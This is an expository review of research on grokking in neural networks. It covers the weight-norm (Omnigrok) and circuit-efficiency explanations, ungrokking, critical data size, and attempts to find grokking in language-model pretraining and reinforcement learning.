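In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the weight norm at which small networks began to generalize on modular addition. At p = 59 and γ = 1, the average norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction varied from 30% to 65%. With γ = 3, it stayed near 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalize changed by a factor of seven. These results agree well with the first premise, at least for solutions that ordinary training finds.

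However, w_c changed with γ even for the same network and task. It fell from about 63 at γ = 0.3 to 55 at γ = 1 and 49 at γ = 3, as expected if the norm settles where decay balances the training loss. It also rose with the size of the task, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. Using the formula to predict the delay in a new run therefore requires a measurement of w_c under similar settings. Reaching w_c is also not strictly necessary for generalization, since networks that Truong and colleagues held at larger norms still generalized, but later.

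The reply answers the rescaling objection, but if good solutions exist at every norm, the U-shaped curve describes which solutions training tends to find, and the theory has to explain that tendency. Liu and colleagues say that the U shape is empirically common, not universal. For homogeneous networks with large initial weights and weak decay, Lyu and colleagues prove that training moves from the first solution to a different one after a time of about (1/γ) ln α, which matches the Omnigrok formula when w_c is at α = 1.

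Liu and Tegmark, who co-wrote *Omnigrok*, later questioned whether the norm is the right quantity to follow. Their 2023 paper with Zhong, *Grokking as Compression*, points out that a network without nonlinear units can compute only a single linear map, however many layers it has, while its norm can take almost any value. They proposed counting roughly how many different linear maps a network uses across its inputs. To estimate this *linear mapping number*, they varied the input along a straight line from one input to another and measured how straight the path of the outputs was.

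This number fell steadily between memorization and generalization on modular addition, the composition of permutations of four objects, and a task that compares strings of bits. Its relation to the test loss was almost linear, whereas the weight norm's was complicated and nonlinear. A falling norm may accompany the simplification that improves generalization without being a good measure of that simplification.

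## Inducing and removing grokking by changing the weight norm

If an excessively large weight norm causes delayed generalization, enlarging the initial weights should make networks grok on tasks where they normally don't, and keeping the norm small should stop them from grokking on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested both predictions.

### Handwritten digits

A network with standard initial weights does not grok when trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. Its accuracy on new digits rises along with its training accuracy. To delay generalization, Liu and colleagues kept only 1,000 random images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with squared error and AdamW. The network quickly fitted the training images, but its accuracy on new images improved much later.

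Liu and colleagues had already reported this experiment in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, where they presented it as the first case of grokking on a standard benchmark. They varied the weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer, which they treated as the decoder. Enough weight decay removed the delay, while networks with little weight decay and a low learning rate in the last layer only memorized. They used a lower accuracy cutoff for this task, 60%, which suggests that the late improvement was less complete than in arithmetic.

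*Omnigrok* measures the reduced training and test errors for many combinations of weight norm and training set size. As the theory predicts, raising the norm above the standard one (α = 1) increased the test error but not the training error, and adding data lowered the test error again. These measurements also let us define critical data size as the smallest training set that reaches a given test error at any norm. This definition applies to any supervised task, whereas the effective theory's definition requires knowing the ideal representation.

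Liu and colleagues also varied the weight decay γ with α = 9. If w_c is the standard norm, the formula predicts a delay of ln(9)/(ηγ) steps, which at η = 0.001 is about 2,200 for γ = 1 and 22,000 for γ = 0.1. The measured times were roughly proportional to 1/γ in this range. With weaker decay, the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the training procedure itself has a regularizing effect.

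Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated the MNIST experiment without weight decay for about ten million steps. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million, while the weight norm grew, so a falling norm cannot explain generalization in these runs. By the end, test accuracy had dropped to about 50%, although training accuracy was still perfect. Adding weight decay made this drop smaller.

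*Grokfast* (2024) shortens the delay by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. Together with a weight decay of 2.0, this cut the delay on MNIST by a factor of 22. The simple formula assumes that the gradient is negligible during the delay, in which case amplifying it would have little effect. The speedup therefore suggests that the gradient does matter, though the strong weight decay may account for part of the gain. Rescaling the network's output can also remove the MNIST delay, a result associated with the lazy-to-rich explanation.

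After a reviewer suggested that the MNIST result depended on squared error, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. They needed a much larger initial norm, α = 100, and used only 200 images. Test accuracy rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time, and then climbed to about 75%. Chance accuracy is 10%, so the network had partly generalized long before the late improvement.

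### Film reviews and molecules

The effect was weaker still on text. Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to classify film reviews from the 50,000-review IMDb dataset as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews, α = 6 and γ = 1, it overfitted within about 100 steps and started to generalize at around step 1,000. They describe the signal as weak, with a less sharp jump than on MNIST. The comparison network, with standard initial weights and no weight decay, generalized early. The two runs differed in both initialization and decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

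The molecule experiment is cleaner because only the initialization changed. The data came from QM9, a database of small molecules, and the network predicted how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's electron cloud. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. This delay did not occur with α = 1. Neither network used weight decay, so here too, something else must have caused the late improvement.

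With 50,000 reviews or 3,000 molecules, the training and test losses had similar U shapes. No range of norms remained in which a network would fit the training data but fail on new examples, so enlarging the weights could not produce grokking in this way. (In principle, the training loss should never rise with the norm. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to optimization problems at very large norms.)

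The same method can produce a much longer delay on the same reviews. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb with α = 10 and γ = 0.01. Its test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. They also produced grokking on Yelp reviews, but only after cutting the dataset to a tenth of its size. With the full Yelp dataset, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. On IMDb, more data did not remove the delay, and the time to generalize leveled off at around 400,000 steps.

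These results show that networks can grok on ordinary data, but not that they commonly do. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that grokking outside algorithmic tasks relies on greatly inflated initial weights, and that networks generalized normally in the studies they know of that did not inflate the weights. They conclude that grokking is an edge case, useful for testing general theories of learning but of little practical concern in itself.

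### Removing the delay from modular addition

Transformers grok on modular addition at the standard initialization, so here the weight-norm explanation predicts that keeping the norm small should remove grokking. In the transformer that Liu and colleagues tracked on addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorization and fell during generalization, so it became too large only as the network fitted its training data.

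They then trained a transformer with a constant weight norm. They set the initial weights to 0.8 of the standard size and rescaled them after every update to keep the norm fixed. Training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay almost disappeared.

In transformers whose weight norm was not fixed, trained on 30% of the pairs, the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay γ over about two orders of magnitude. The constant of proportionality depended on the random seed, so some networks were slower than others at every value of γ.

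Liu and colleagues also measured the reduced losses for different norms and training fractions. The training loss was L-shaped and the test loss U-shaped for α between 0.1 and 4. Below a training fraction of about 0.25, the networks did not generalize well at any norm. This agrees with the results of Nanda's team, whose networks needed 20 to 30% of the pairs for the same modulus.

The constrained transformer is the strongest evidence in *Omnigrok* that the norm matters, because it shows the effect of an intervention. However, the intervention both lowered the starting norm and kept the norm from growing. A small norm also keeps the network's scores small, so the training loss stays high enough to keep changing the weights. This might be why the delay disappears, and the landscape below suggests how.

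### Why arithmetic needs no enlarged weights

Liu and colleagues explain the difference between arithmetic and images through the representation. A decoder needs larger weights to fit the training data when the embeddings are disordered than when they are ordered:

w_c(disordered) > w_c(ordered)

When a network learns ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to 96, random embeddings give the 4,753 pairs 4,753 different vector sums, so the decoder has to learn the answer to each training pair separately. If the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, pairs that add to the same number have the same vector sum, which leaves only 193 different inputs. A weight norm that suits the random embeddings at the start of training is therefore too large once the embeddings are evenly spaced.

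To study this, they returned to the toy model that adds two embeddings before decoding them. They described the embeddings R by a single number m, the *representation messiness*:

R = m · R_random + (1 − m) · R_linear

At m = 0 the embeddings lie on an evenly spaced line, and at m = 1 they are random. The researchers froze m and the decoder's weight norm w at many combinations of values, and for each combination trained only the direction of the decoder's weights. This gave them a training loss and a test loss for each point on a map with w on one axis and m on the other.

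On the training map, a boundary separates small norms, where the loss is high and its gradients are steep, from large norms, where the loss is close to zero whatever the value of m. In this flat region, the training loss exerts almost no force on the embeddings, but the test loss depends strongly on m and is low only when the embeddings are nearly ordered. The boundary slopes because less ordered embeddings need a larger norm to reach low training loss.

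A network's movement on this map follows

dw/dt = −η_D (∂ℓ/∂w + γw)

dm/dt = −η_R ∂ℓ/∂m

where ℓ is the reduced training loss, and η_D and η_R are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. A typical run starts with messy embeddings in the steep region. It quickly reduces its training loss by increasing w, and momentum can carry it well into the flat region. At this point it has memorized the training data. Both gradients are now practically zero, so m stays constant while weight decay slowly reduces w.

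Eventually w reaches the boundary, where the decoder is barely large enough to fit the data with such messy embeddings. Any further decay raises the training loss, which pushes w up and m down. Weight decay opposes the increase in w, but nothing opposes the decrease in m, so the network moves along the boundary. Its embeddings become more ordered as its norm shrinks, until it reaches the solution that generalizes.

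### The time along the path

Both slow stretches of this path have simple lengths if the horizontal axis is ln w. Let L be the total distance in ln w from the point of memorization to the generalizing solution, and let h be the total distance in m. Treat the boundary as a straight line, and let θ be its angle to the ln w axis.

In the flat region, weight decay alone reduces ln w at the speed v = ηγ. The boundary covers a distance of h cot θ in ln w, so the first stretch has length L − h cot θ. The second has length h/sin θ. Along the boundary, the loss cancels the part of the motion that points into the steep region, which leaves a speed of v cos θ. The total time is

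t = (L − h cot θ)/v + h/(v sin θ cos θ)

Since 1/(sin θ cos θ) − cot θ = tan θ, this simplifies to

t = (L + h tan θ)/(ηγ)

The first term is the time weight decay would take to shrink the norm if the embeddings were already ordered. The second is the extra time needed to order them. For example, if L = 2, h = 1, η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the total is 3,000 steps when θ is 45° and about 7,700 when θ is 80°. On a steep boundary, ordering the embeddings barely reduces the norm the decoder needs, so weight decay does little to order them.

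More training data makes the boundary less steep. With random embeddings, the decoder has to fit each additional pair as a new input, but when the embeddings are in order, an additional pair often adds nothing new. The difference between the two norms therefore grows, θ shrinks, and the network generalizes sooner. Liu and colleagues compared training sets of 25, 35, 45 and 55 pairs. For 45 and 55 pairs, the boundary led to the generalizing solution, and θ was smaller for 55. For 25 and 35 pairs, the boundary did not reach that solution, so longer training would not help. If they used the 55-pair table of the first paper, the critical training set size is above 64% of the table, well above the 40% that the effective theory predicts.

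The formula assumes that the embeddings and the decoder have the same learning rate and that the push of the loss is perpendicular to the boundary. The second assumption is exact on a plot of w against m but only approximate when ln w replaces w. Without these simplifications, and with w roughly constant along the boundary, the second term becomes h tan θ/(η_R γ w²). Raising the embeddings' learning rate then shortens the second stretch, which is consistent with the phase diagrams, and both terms are still proportional to 1/γ.

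This path connects the representation theory to the norm theory. In the effective theory, the embeddings move toward order from the start of training, at a rate that does not depend on weight decay. On this path, memorization removes the force on the embeddings, and weight decay restores it by shrinking the decoder. The second account better fits the 1/γ scaling in transformers and Musat's simulation, in which weight decay organized the embeddings into circles even though the training loss was always zero. It also fits the constrained transformer, if the fixed norm kept that model out of the flat region, where memorization would have stopped the embeddings from changing.

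Liu and colleagues call the path a thought experiment. They assume that the direction of the decoder's weights adjusts much faster than w or m, and that the embeddings move in a straight line from their random positions to an ordered arrangement. Real embeddings can change in many other ways, so the formula is better evidence for how the delay depends on γ and the amount of data than for how long the delay lasts in any particular run.

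### Images that are already in order

For comparison, Liu and colleagues mapped the losses for all 60,000 MNIST images in the same way. At m = 1, the inputs were the raw pixels. At m = 0, every pixel had the value of the image's digit, so an image of a 2 consisted entirely of 2s. The training and test losses were similar across the map, and neither depended much on m. Raw pixels are a good enough representation for a network to classify most new digits correctly, so a network that memorizes its training images still does better than chance on new ones. But in arithmetic, a random embedding contains no information about the number it represents.

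The comparison changes both the amount of data and the type of representation. With 1,000 images, the training and test losses differ at large norms, and the researchers used this difference to induce grokking on MNIST. The small effect of m therefore explains why grokking is less dramatic on images, but the large training set also helps prevent it.

### Language models

This explanation suggests that language models might grok, because they have to learn word embeddings from scratch. Liu and colleagues raised the possibility in 2022 but had seen no clear signs of grokking in large language models. They suggested two possible reasons, that the ideal representation of language may be much messier than that of arithmetic and that pretraining may provide a good representation before a model learns a particular task. The second reason could explain why fine-tuned models don't grok, but not why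 grokking would be absent from pretraining, which starts from random weights. Zhu and colleagues add that large datasets and the use of several safeguards against overfitting at once would each shorten any delay in generalization.

Pretraining also fits the definition of grokking poorly. A model usually sees each text about once while learning to predict the next word, so there is no small training set to memorize and no held-out part of the same task. Researchers have had to choose substitutes for both.

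*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could copy from its context. The researchers showed the model 50 sequences of random tokens (units of text), repeated the beginning of one sequence and checked whether the model continued it correctly. For a model with 162 million parameters, the training loss stabilized after 5 billion tokens of text, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. With dropout, the surge came earlier, at 10 billion tokens. The norm theory predicts that weight decay would also make the surge come earlier, but Lv and colleagues do not report this effect, only that weight decay raised the final accuracy. Random sequences are very different from the training text, so the delay may reflect the time needed to extend copying to unfamiliar material.

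Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They report "local" grokking, in which different groups of training texts reach a stable low loss at different times and performance on related test questions improves later. They found no single moment when the model generalized on everything at once. Groups that took longer to reach a low loss also had a longer delay before test performance improved.

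The study's design makes such delays easier to find. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy is bound to jump at that point. They also focused on texts that reached a low loss early, which leaves more time for a delay. A low loss need not mean memorization, since the model could predict some texts accurately before it had seen them.

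The measurements taken inside the model are more informative. OLMoE sends each input through some of its small subnetworks, called experts, and the experts used form the input's route. After the loss on a group of texts leveled off, the routes for different texts kept becoming more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the subject. These correlations are based on at most ten stages of one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily over that run would be strongly correlated.

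Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that study for testing the model only after additional fine-tuning and for having no held-out comparison. They built such a comparison from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version of the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. They then trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and compared accuracy on exposed and unexposed pairs.

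For five types of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on the unexposed ones, but a sixth type showed no lag. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lags, so group size alone can't explain them. Word frequency might explain them, because phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared near the end of training, long after the model had learned to answer it. The lags show that models master some examples of a rule before others, but not that they memorized the first group.

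In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, "grokking" means something else. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles that it could not solve in 128 attempts. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then only fully correct ones. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch, and then its success rate rose to nearly 100%. During the plateau it failed on its training puzzles too, so there was no gap between training and test performance to explain.

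*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives similar plateaus for a model learning tasks of increasing length. When the next length is much harder, the reward on those longer tasks stays near zero for a long time, while practice on shorter tasks keeps improving the features that both lengths require. This resembles the hidden progress that Nanda's team found in modular addition, although here the plateau is in the training reward.

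Fine-tuning on worked solutions comes closer to the conditions for grokking, because the model sees the same examples many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, many passes over a small set of long solutions improved results on new problems more than fewer passes over a larger set. But the gains leveled off once the model had fully memorized its training solutions, whereas in grokking most of the improvement comes after memorization.

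## The circuit-efficiency explanation

*Omnigrok* argues, in part, that a decoder needs a larger weight norm to fit disordered embeddings than ordered ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) based their whole explanation on this kind of comparison in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores a *circuit*, and they suppose that a network can contain two at once, one that memorizes the training examples and one that follows the general rule.

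A circuit's *efficiency* is how high a score it gives the correct answer for a given weight norm. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as this score rises, but higher scores normally require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. If both circuits fit the training data, the network can keep the same scores at a smaller norm by relying more on the efficient one.

Grokking then needs three ingredients:

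1. Both circuits fit the training data, but only one generalizes.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

The network memorizes first because that is faster. Later, as the generalizing circuit develops, training strengthens it and weakens the memorizing circuit, and test accuracy rises.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues replaced the network with two fixed lookup tables. Table G gives the correct answer a score of 1 on every input. Table M does so on training inputs, but on each test input it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. All other scores are zero. Training changes only the strengths of the two tables, s_G and s_M:

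scores = s_G · G + s_M · M

On each test input, the right answer scores s_G and one wrong answer scores s_M. The model therefore gets every test input wrong until s_G exceeds s_M, and then gets them all right.

The simulation borrows its costs from ReLU networks without biases, whose output grows as the norm to the power κ when they have κ layers. Raising a circuit's strength to s therefore multiplies its norm by s^(1/κ). If P_G and P_M are the norms at strength 1, the penalty from weight decay is proportional to

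γ(P_G² s_G^(2/κ) + P_M² s_M^(2/κ))

Each strength is the product of two trainable numbers, whose starting values control how quickly it grows. The first starts at zero, and its gradient is proportional to the second. The second starts at 1 for table M and 0.005 for table G, so at the first step s_G grows 40,000 times more slowly than s_M.

With P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, the simulation grokked. The generalizing table gained little strength until about step 2,500, then displaced the memorizing one. The test loss and the total norm both fell late.

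Raising P_G to 4 made the generalizing table the less efficient of the two, and the test loss stayed high. When both tables started at equal speed, the delay disappeared and the test loss fell along with the training loss. Varma and colleagues did not simulate removing the first ingredient, a table that is right on test inputs, but test accuracy cannot rise without one.

The final balance between the tables follows from a short calculation. They agree on the training inputs, so the training loss depends only on s_G + s_M. Minimizing the penalty for a fixed sum gives, when κ is below 2,

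s_G/s_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

In the run that grokked, the exponent is 3 and the ratio is 2³ = 8. When κ is 2 or more, all the strength goes to the more efficient table. The decay strength γ cancels in both cases, so it affects how large the scores become but not how they are divided between the two tables.

### Why memorizing costs more as data grow

Suppose a network has trained with weight decay on D examples, and the experimenter adds one more. A generalizing circuit already answers any new example correctly, so its parameter norm, P_G, should stay constant as D grows. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets the new example wrong and needs a larger norm to fit it, so its norm, P_M, should rise with D.

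For a handful of examples, memorizing presumably requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two norms are equal the *critical dataset size*, D_crit. They expect grokking well above D_crit and only memorization well below it. On a very small task, even the full table of examples may be smaller than D_crit.

An illustration, not taken from their paper, shows how the balance could shift. If each memorized example adds the same amount to the squared norm, P_M grows as √D. With κ = 1.2, the formula above then becomes

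s_G/s_M = (D/D_crit)^1.5

At twice the critical size, the generalizing circuit would be 2.8 times as strong as the memorizing one.

The threshold should not depend on γ, because stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. This assumes that norm and scores grow together in the same way in both circuits. If κ differed between them, which circuit has the smaller penalty could depend on the size of the scores, which γ affects.

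Later papers have tried to derive the difference in efficiency. Truong and colleagues, in their work on the delay formula, argue that a solution to modular addition using K frequencies needs a norm of order √K, while memorizing solutions typically have one of order √p. For p = 113 and five frequencies, the memorizing norm would be about 4.8 times as large, if the constants are equal. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the solution. Their memorizing norm also doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so it can't explain a critical data size. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, counts neurons instead. In a two-layer network with complex-valued weights, 2p − 2 hidden neurons, or 224 for p = 113, are enough to add modulo p. Storing each possible input pair in its own neuron would take 12,769.

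### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure memorization alone, they gave the training examples random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To measure generalization alone, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose scores came almost entirely (over 95%) from the cosine waves Nanda's team had identified. They varied the weight decay, the amount of data and the random seed, then compared the norms of networks with similar scores.

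The results went in the predicted direction. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach the same score, while the norm that generalizing networks needed stayed the same. However, results varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

The evidence supported the exact formula less well. In an online discussion of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a member of the team wrote that they had expected norm and scores in real networks to follow the power law with exponent κ, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. One possible explanation is that a network trained on random answers may memorize differently from one trained on correct answers.

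The explanation also simplifies by assuming that the two circuits have separate norms and combine only in the final scores. Varma called this assumption "completely unrealistic" in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP. In trained networks, much of the norm is in the same weights before and after generalization, far more than chance would produce. Varma guesses that both circuits use whichever weights happened to start large.

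The shift between circuits is visible within a single training run. Varma and colleagues attributed the part of the scores that follows the cosine waves to the generalizing circuit and the rest to the memorizing one. This method somewhat overstates the generalizing circuit's contribution, because memorized answers also contribute to the waves. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the generalizing circuit gave the correct answer a higher score than the memorizing one did. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

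### Ungrokking

If training favors the more efficient circuit, a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues called this *ungrokking* and tested for it by training networks on the full addition table, then continuing on a small part of it. One set of runs used seven sizes for the smaller training set, between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each.

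Final test accuracy dropped sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero once the reduced set was small enough, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The curves of test accuracy against set size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay, as expected from the cancellation of γ. Networks also ungrokked on nine other tasks with remainders or permutations, and in most of them the threshold again did not move with weight decay.

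Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, but in these experiments the researchers only removed examples, and the remaining ones still fit the rule the networks had learned. It is hard to see why a network would lose a rule that fits all its data unless another solution had become more efficient.

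### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows either for one circuit to take over or for the network to settle on a mixture and generalize only partly. The lookup-table formula gives a mixture only for κ below 2. A transformer passes its inputs through more than two layers of weights, so a naive reading would suggest one circuit taking over. Varma and colleagues left the question to experiment.

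The experiment was difficult because networks take extremely long to generalize on so little data, and because the critical dataset size differs between random seeds. The researchers therefore chose 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size, and trained ten networks at each. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling test accuracy. One run finished at 83% test accuracy after several temporary spikes.

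Many more runs paused at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs (passes through the training set) and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the norm dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 100%. The researchers suspect that the network found a succession of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They also expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training, so the six cases support slow competition more than a stable mixture.

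The outcome also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples could end near 70% test accuracy, but networks first trained on the full table fell to that level only when further trained on just 800 to 1,000 examples. If the relative efficiency of the two circuits alone determined the outcome, both groups should reach the same accuracy on the same amount of data. Varma and colleagues found that, on small datasets, starting from a generalizing network always led to a lower training loss than starting from random weights. Training from scratch evidently gets stuck at solutions that are not the most efficient available, and they concede that a single critical dataset size is an "oversimplified" concept.

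### Three meanings of critical data size

Papers on grokking use the term "critical data size" for at least three different thresholds.

| Enough data to | What the threshold depends on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| determine the structure of the embeddings | the number of independent equations | 40% of the pairs, for ordinary addition at p = 10 |
| make generalizing cheaper than memorizing | the norm each circuit needs | below about 12%, for addition modulo 113 |
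| generalize before training stops | the speed of learning and the length of the run | about 25%, for addition modulo 107 |

The last estimate comes from *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025). They trained transformers for 15,000 to 30,000 epochs, and none grokked with 25% of the table or less. They describe 25% as the point below which generalization becomes impossible, and attribute the same figure to Varma and colleagues. But Varma and colleagues used 1,500 to 2,050 examples, only 12 to 16% of the 12,769 pairs, and some of their networks reached perfect test accuracy after training hundreds of times longer. The 25% limit therefore applies to runs of 15,000 to 30,000 epochs.

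A second experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a network on 20% of the table for modulus 107 while also training it to imitate the outputs of a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. It generalized quickly, whereas a network trained without the teacher had not generalized after 30,000 iterations. If memorizing is less efficient than generalizing at 20%, as the longer runs suggest, the teacher may only have helped the student find the more efficient solution sooner. But the teacher also changed the training objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on speed.

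The amount of data needed to generalize also depends on the network's size. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. Networks of width 64 came close to perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, or 23% of the addition table, while networks of width 32 needed 4,000. At both widths, networks generalized partially with up to about 1,000 fewer examples. The team attributes the difference between widths to circuit efficiency, but it measured final accuracy instead of weight norms, so slower learning in narrow networks could also contribute.

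At width 8 with 3,000 examples, some networks too small to memorize all their data memorized part of it, then began to generalize, which also raised their training accuracy. Their norm tended to grow as they generalized. The training loss itself pushes such a network toward the rule, because the network lacks the capacity to memorize the remaining examples. A medium-sized network trained on the same data can memorize everything and may not generalize, while a large one groks. Huang and colleagues use these differences to explain *double descent*, in which test performance first improves with network size, then worsens, then improves again.

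Tian derives a threshold without comparing norms. In his two-layer networks, each hidden neuron at first learns independently, by increasing a function whose local maxima are the features it can learn. With the full table, every maximum is a single-frequency wave. About p ln p random examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to preserve these maxima, so the required share of the table falls as (ln p)/p. Raising p from 113 to 401 would cut this share by a factor of 2.8. The threshold in trained networks followed this curve. With too few examples, the maxima can become features that only memorize, which would also explain ungrokking.

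Near the boundary, both kinds of peak exist, and the learning rate can determine which one a network reaches. At p = 127, networks trained on 20% of the table generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but not at 0.005. The learning rate doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient, so this is further evidence that the outcome depends on the path of training as well as the efficiency of the final circuit.

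### What changes for the two MIT theories

Ungrokking is a problem for the effective theory of Liu and colleagues. Once the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, the effective loss is zero. Removing training examples removes equations but creates no force that would disturb the line. The theory can explain why a small dataset fails to produce structure, but not why a network would lose structure it already has. Varma and colleagues add that having enough data to determine a structure doesn't explain partial generalization either. In their account, the effective theory still describes how one kind of generalizing circuit forms.

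*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* also offers an explanation for *Omnigrok*'s results on images. It suggests that both circuits exist in image models and that the generalizing one is already more efficient, but that under standard conditions it develops too fast for anyone to notice a delay. Enlarging the initial weights slows it down, which supplies the third ingredient of grokking, a generalizing circuit that develops more slowly than the memorizing one. In the online discussion, a member of the paper's team said they did not know why large weights would have this effect. A reader pointed out that Adam changes each weight by a roughly fixed amount, so larger weights change more slowly in relative terms. That would slow memorization as well, and the team member could only suggest that both circuits normally develop too quickly for the difference to show.

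In the same discussion, the team member judged that the initial-scale explanation does not bear on any of the four predictions. This is too harsh on the second half of *Omnigrok*, where more data widen the gap in norm between ordered and disordered embeddings, and with too few pairs the network never reaches the generalizing solution. This result is close to a critical data size based on norm, although Liu and colleagues did not use it to predict ungrokking.

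Efficiency also addresses the strongest objection to a special norm w_c, which is that a ReLU network's weights can be rescaled to any norm without changing the classifier. Comparing circuits *at equal scores* rules out rescaling that changes the scores. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor is still a problem, because it changes the norm but not the scores. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking solutions with the *local learning coefficient* λ, a measure of complexity that such rescaling does not affect. In the underlying Bayesian theory, a region of solutions that fit n examples equally well has a probability roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 3,000 examples, lowering λ by 1 makes a region about 3,000 times as probable. This calculation shows which solution is favored in the end, but not how long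 training takes to reach it.

*Omnigrok* explains the timing better because it gives a formula for the delay. Varma and colleagues list as open questions why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks and why generalizing circuits develop slowly.

### Measuring the two speeds

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested the third ingredient by timing memorization and generalization separately. They trained small transformers on half the table for division modulo p and recorded when accuracy on the other half reached 99%. To time memorization alone, they trained the same networks on an equal number of examples with random answers.

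The time to memorize depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's storage capacity that the random answers would fill. They estimated this capacity at about 0.785 bits per weight, and the time at

T_mem ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f) epochs

Memorization takes about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the network's capacity and 3,100 when they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data faster. Many small networks had room to memorize the whole training set but generalized without delay, because learning the rule took them less time than memorizing. As the networks grew, the time to memorize fell faster than the time to generalize. The size at which all ten runs showed a delay rose and fell with the size at which the two times became equal, though with a consistent offset.

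The fitted formulas also predicted that beyond a modulus of about 168, networks of any size would fail to grok consistently, because half the table would take too long to memorize. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the network sizes tested showed a delay in all ten runs. This agrees with the results of Nanda's team, whose networks showed no delay at a modulus of 401.

These results strongly support the view that grokking requires memorization to be faster than generalization. However, the two times are not fully independent of the outcome, because the networks that learned division could also memorize, which may have increased the measured time to generalize.

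### The gap without weight decay

The explanation relies on weight decay to favor efficient circuits, yet in the division run by Power and colleagues, the network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and argue that it makes the explanation incomplete rather than wrong. Gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits. If this adds to the effect of weight decay, generalization should come later as weight decay weakens, but still happen without any. This is plausible, but they neither identified the additional effect nor measured it, so their argument doesn't limit how long the delay should be without weight decay.

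Singh and colleagues go further and reject efficiency as a cause, because their students trained without weight decay still generalized while the weight norm grew throughout training. This doesn't rule out efficiency, which is the relation between the scores and the norm, because the scores may have grown too. It does show that networks can generalize without the norm falling first.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay from a network that had already grokked a task with nested brackets, and accuracy dropped by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the network's later compression, not its generalization. But removing weight decay after grokking can't show what caused the grokking, and the efficiency account gives no reason to expect a network to return to memorizing when the decay stops and its data stay the same.

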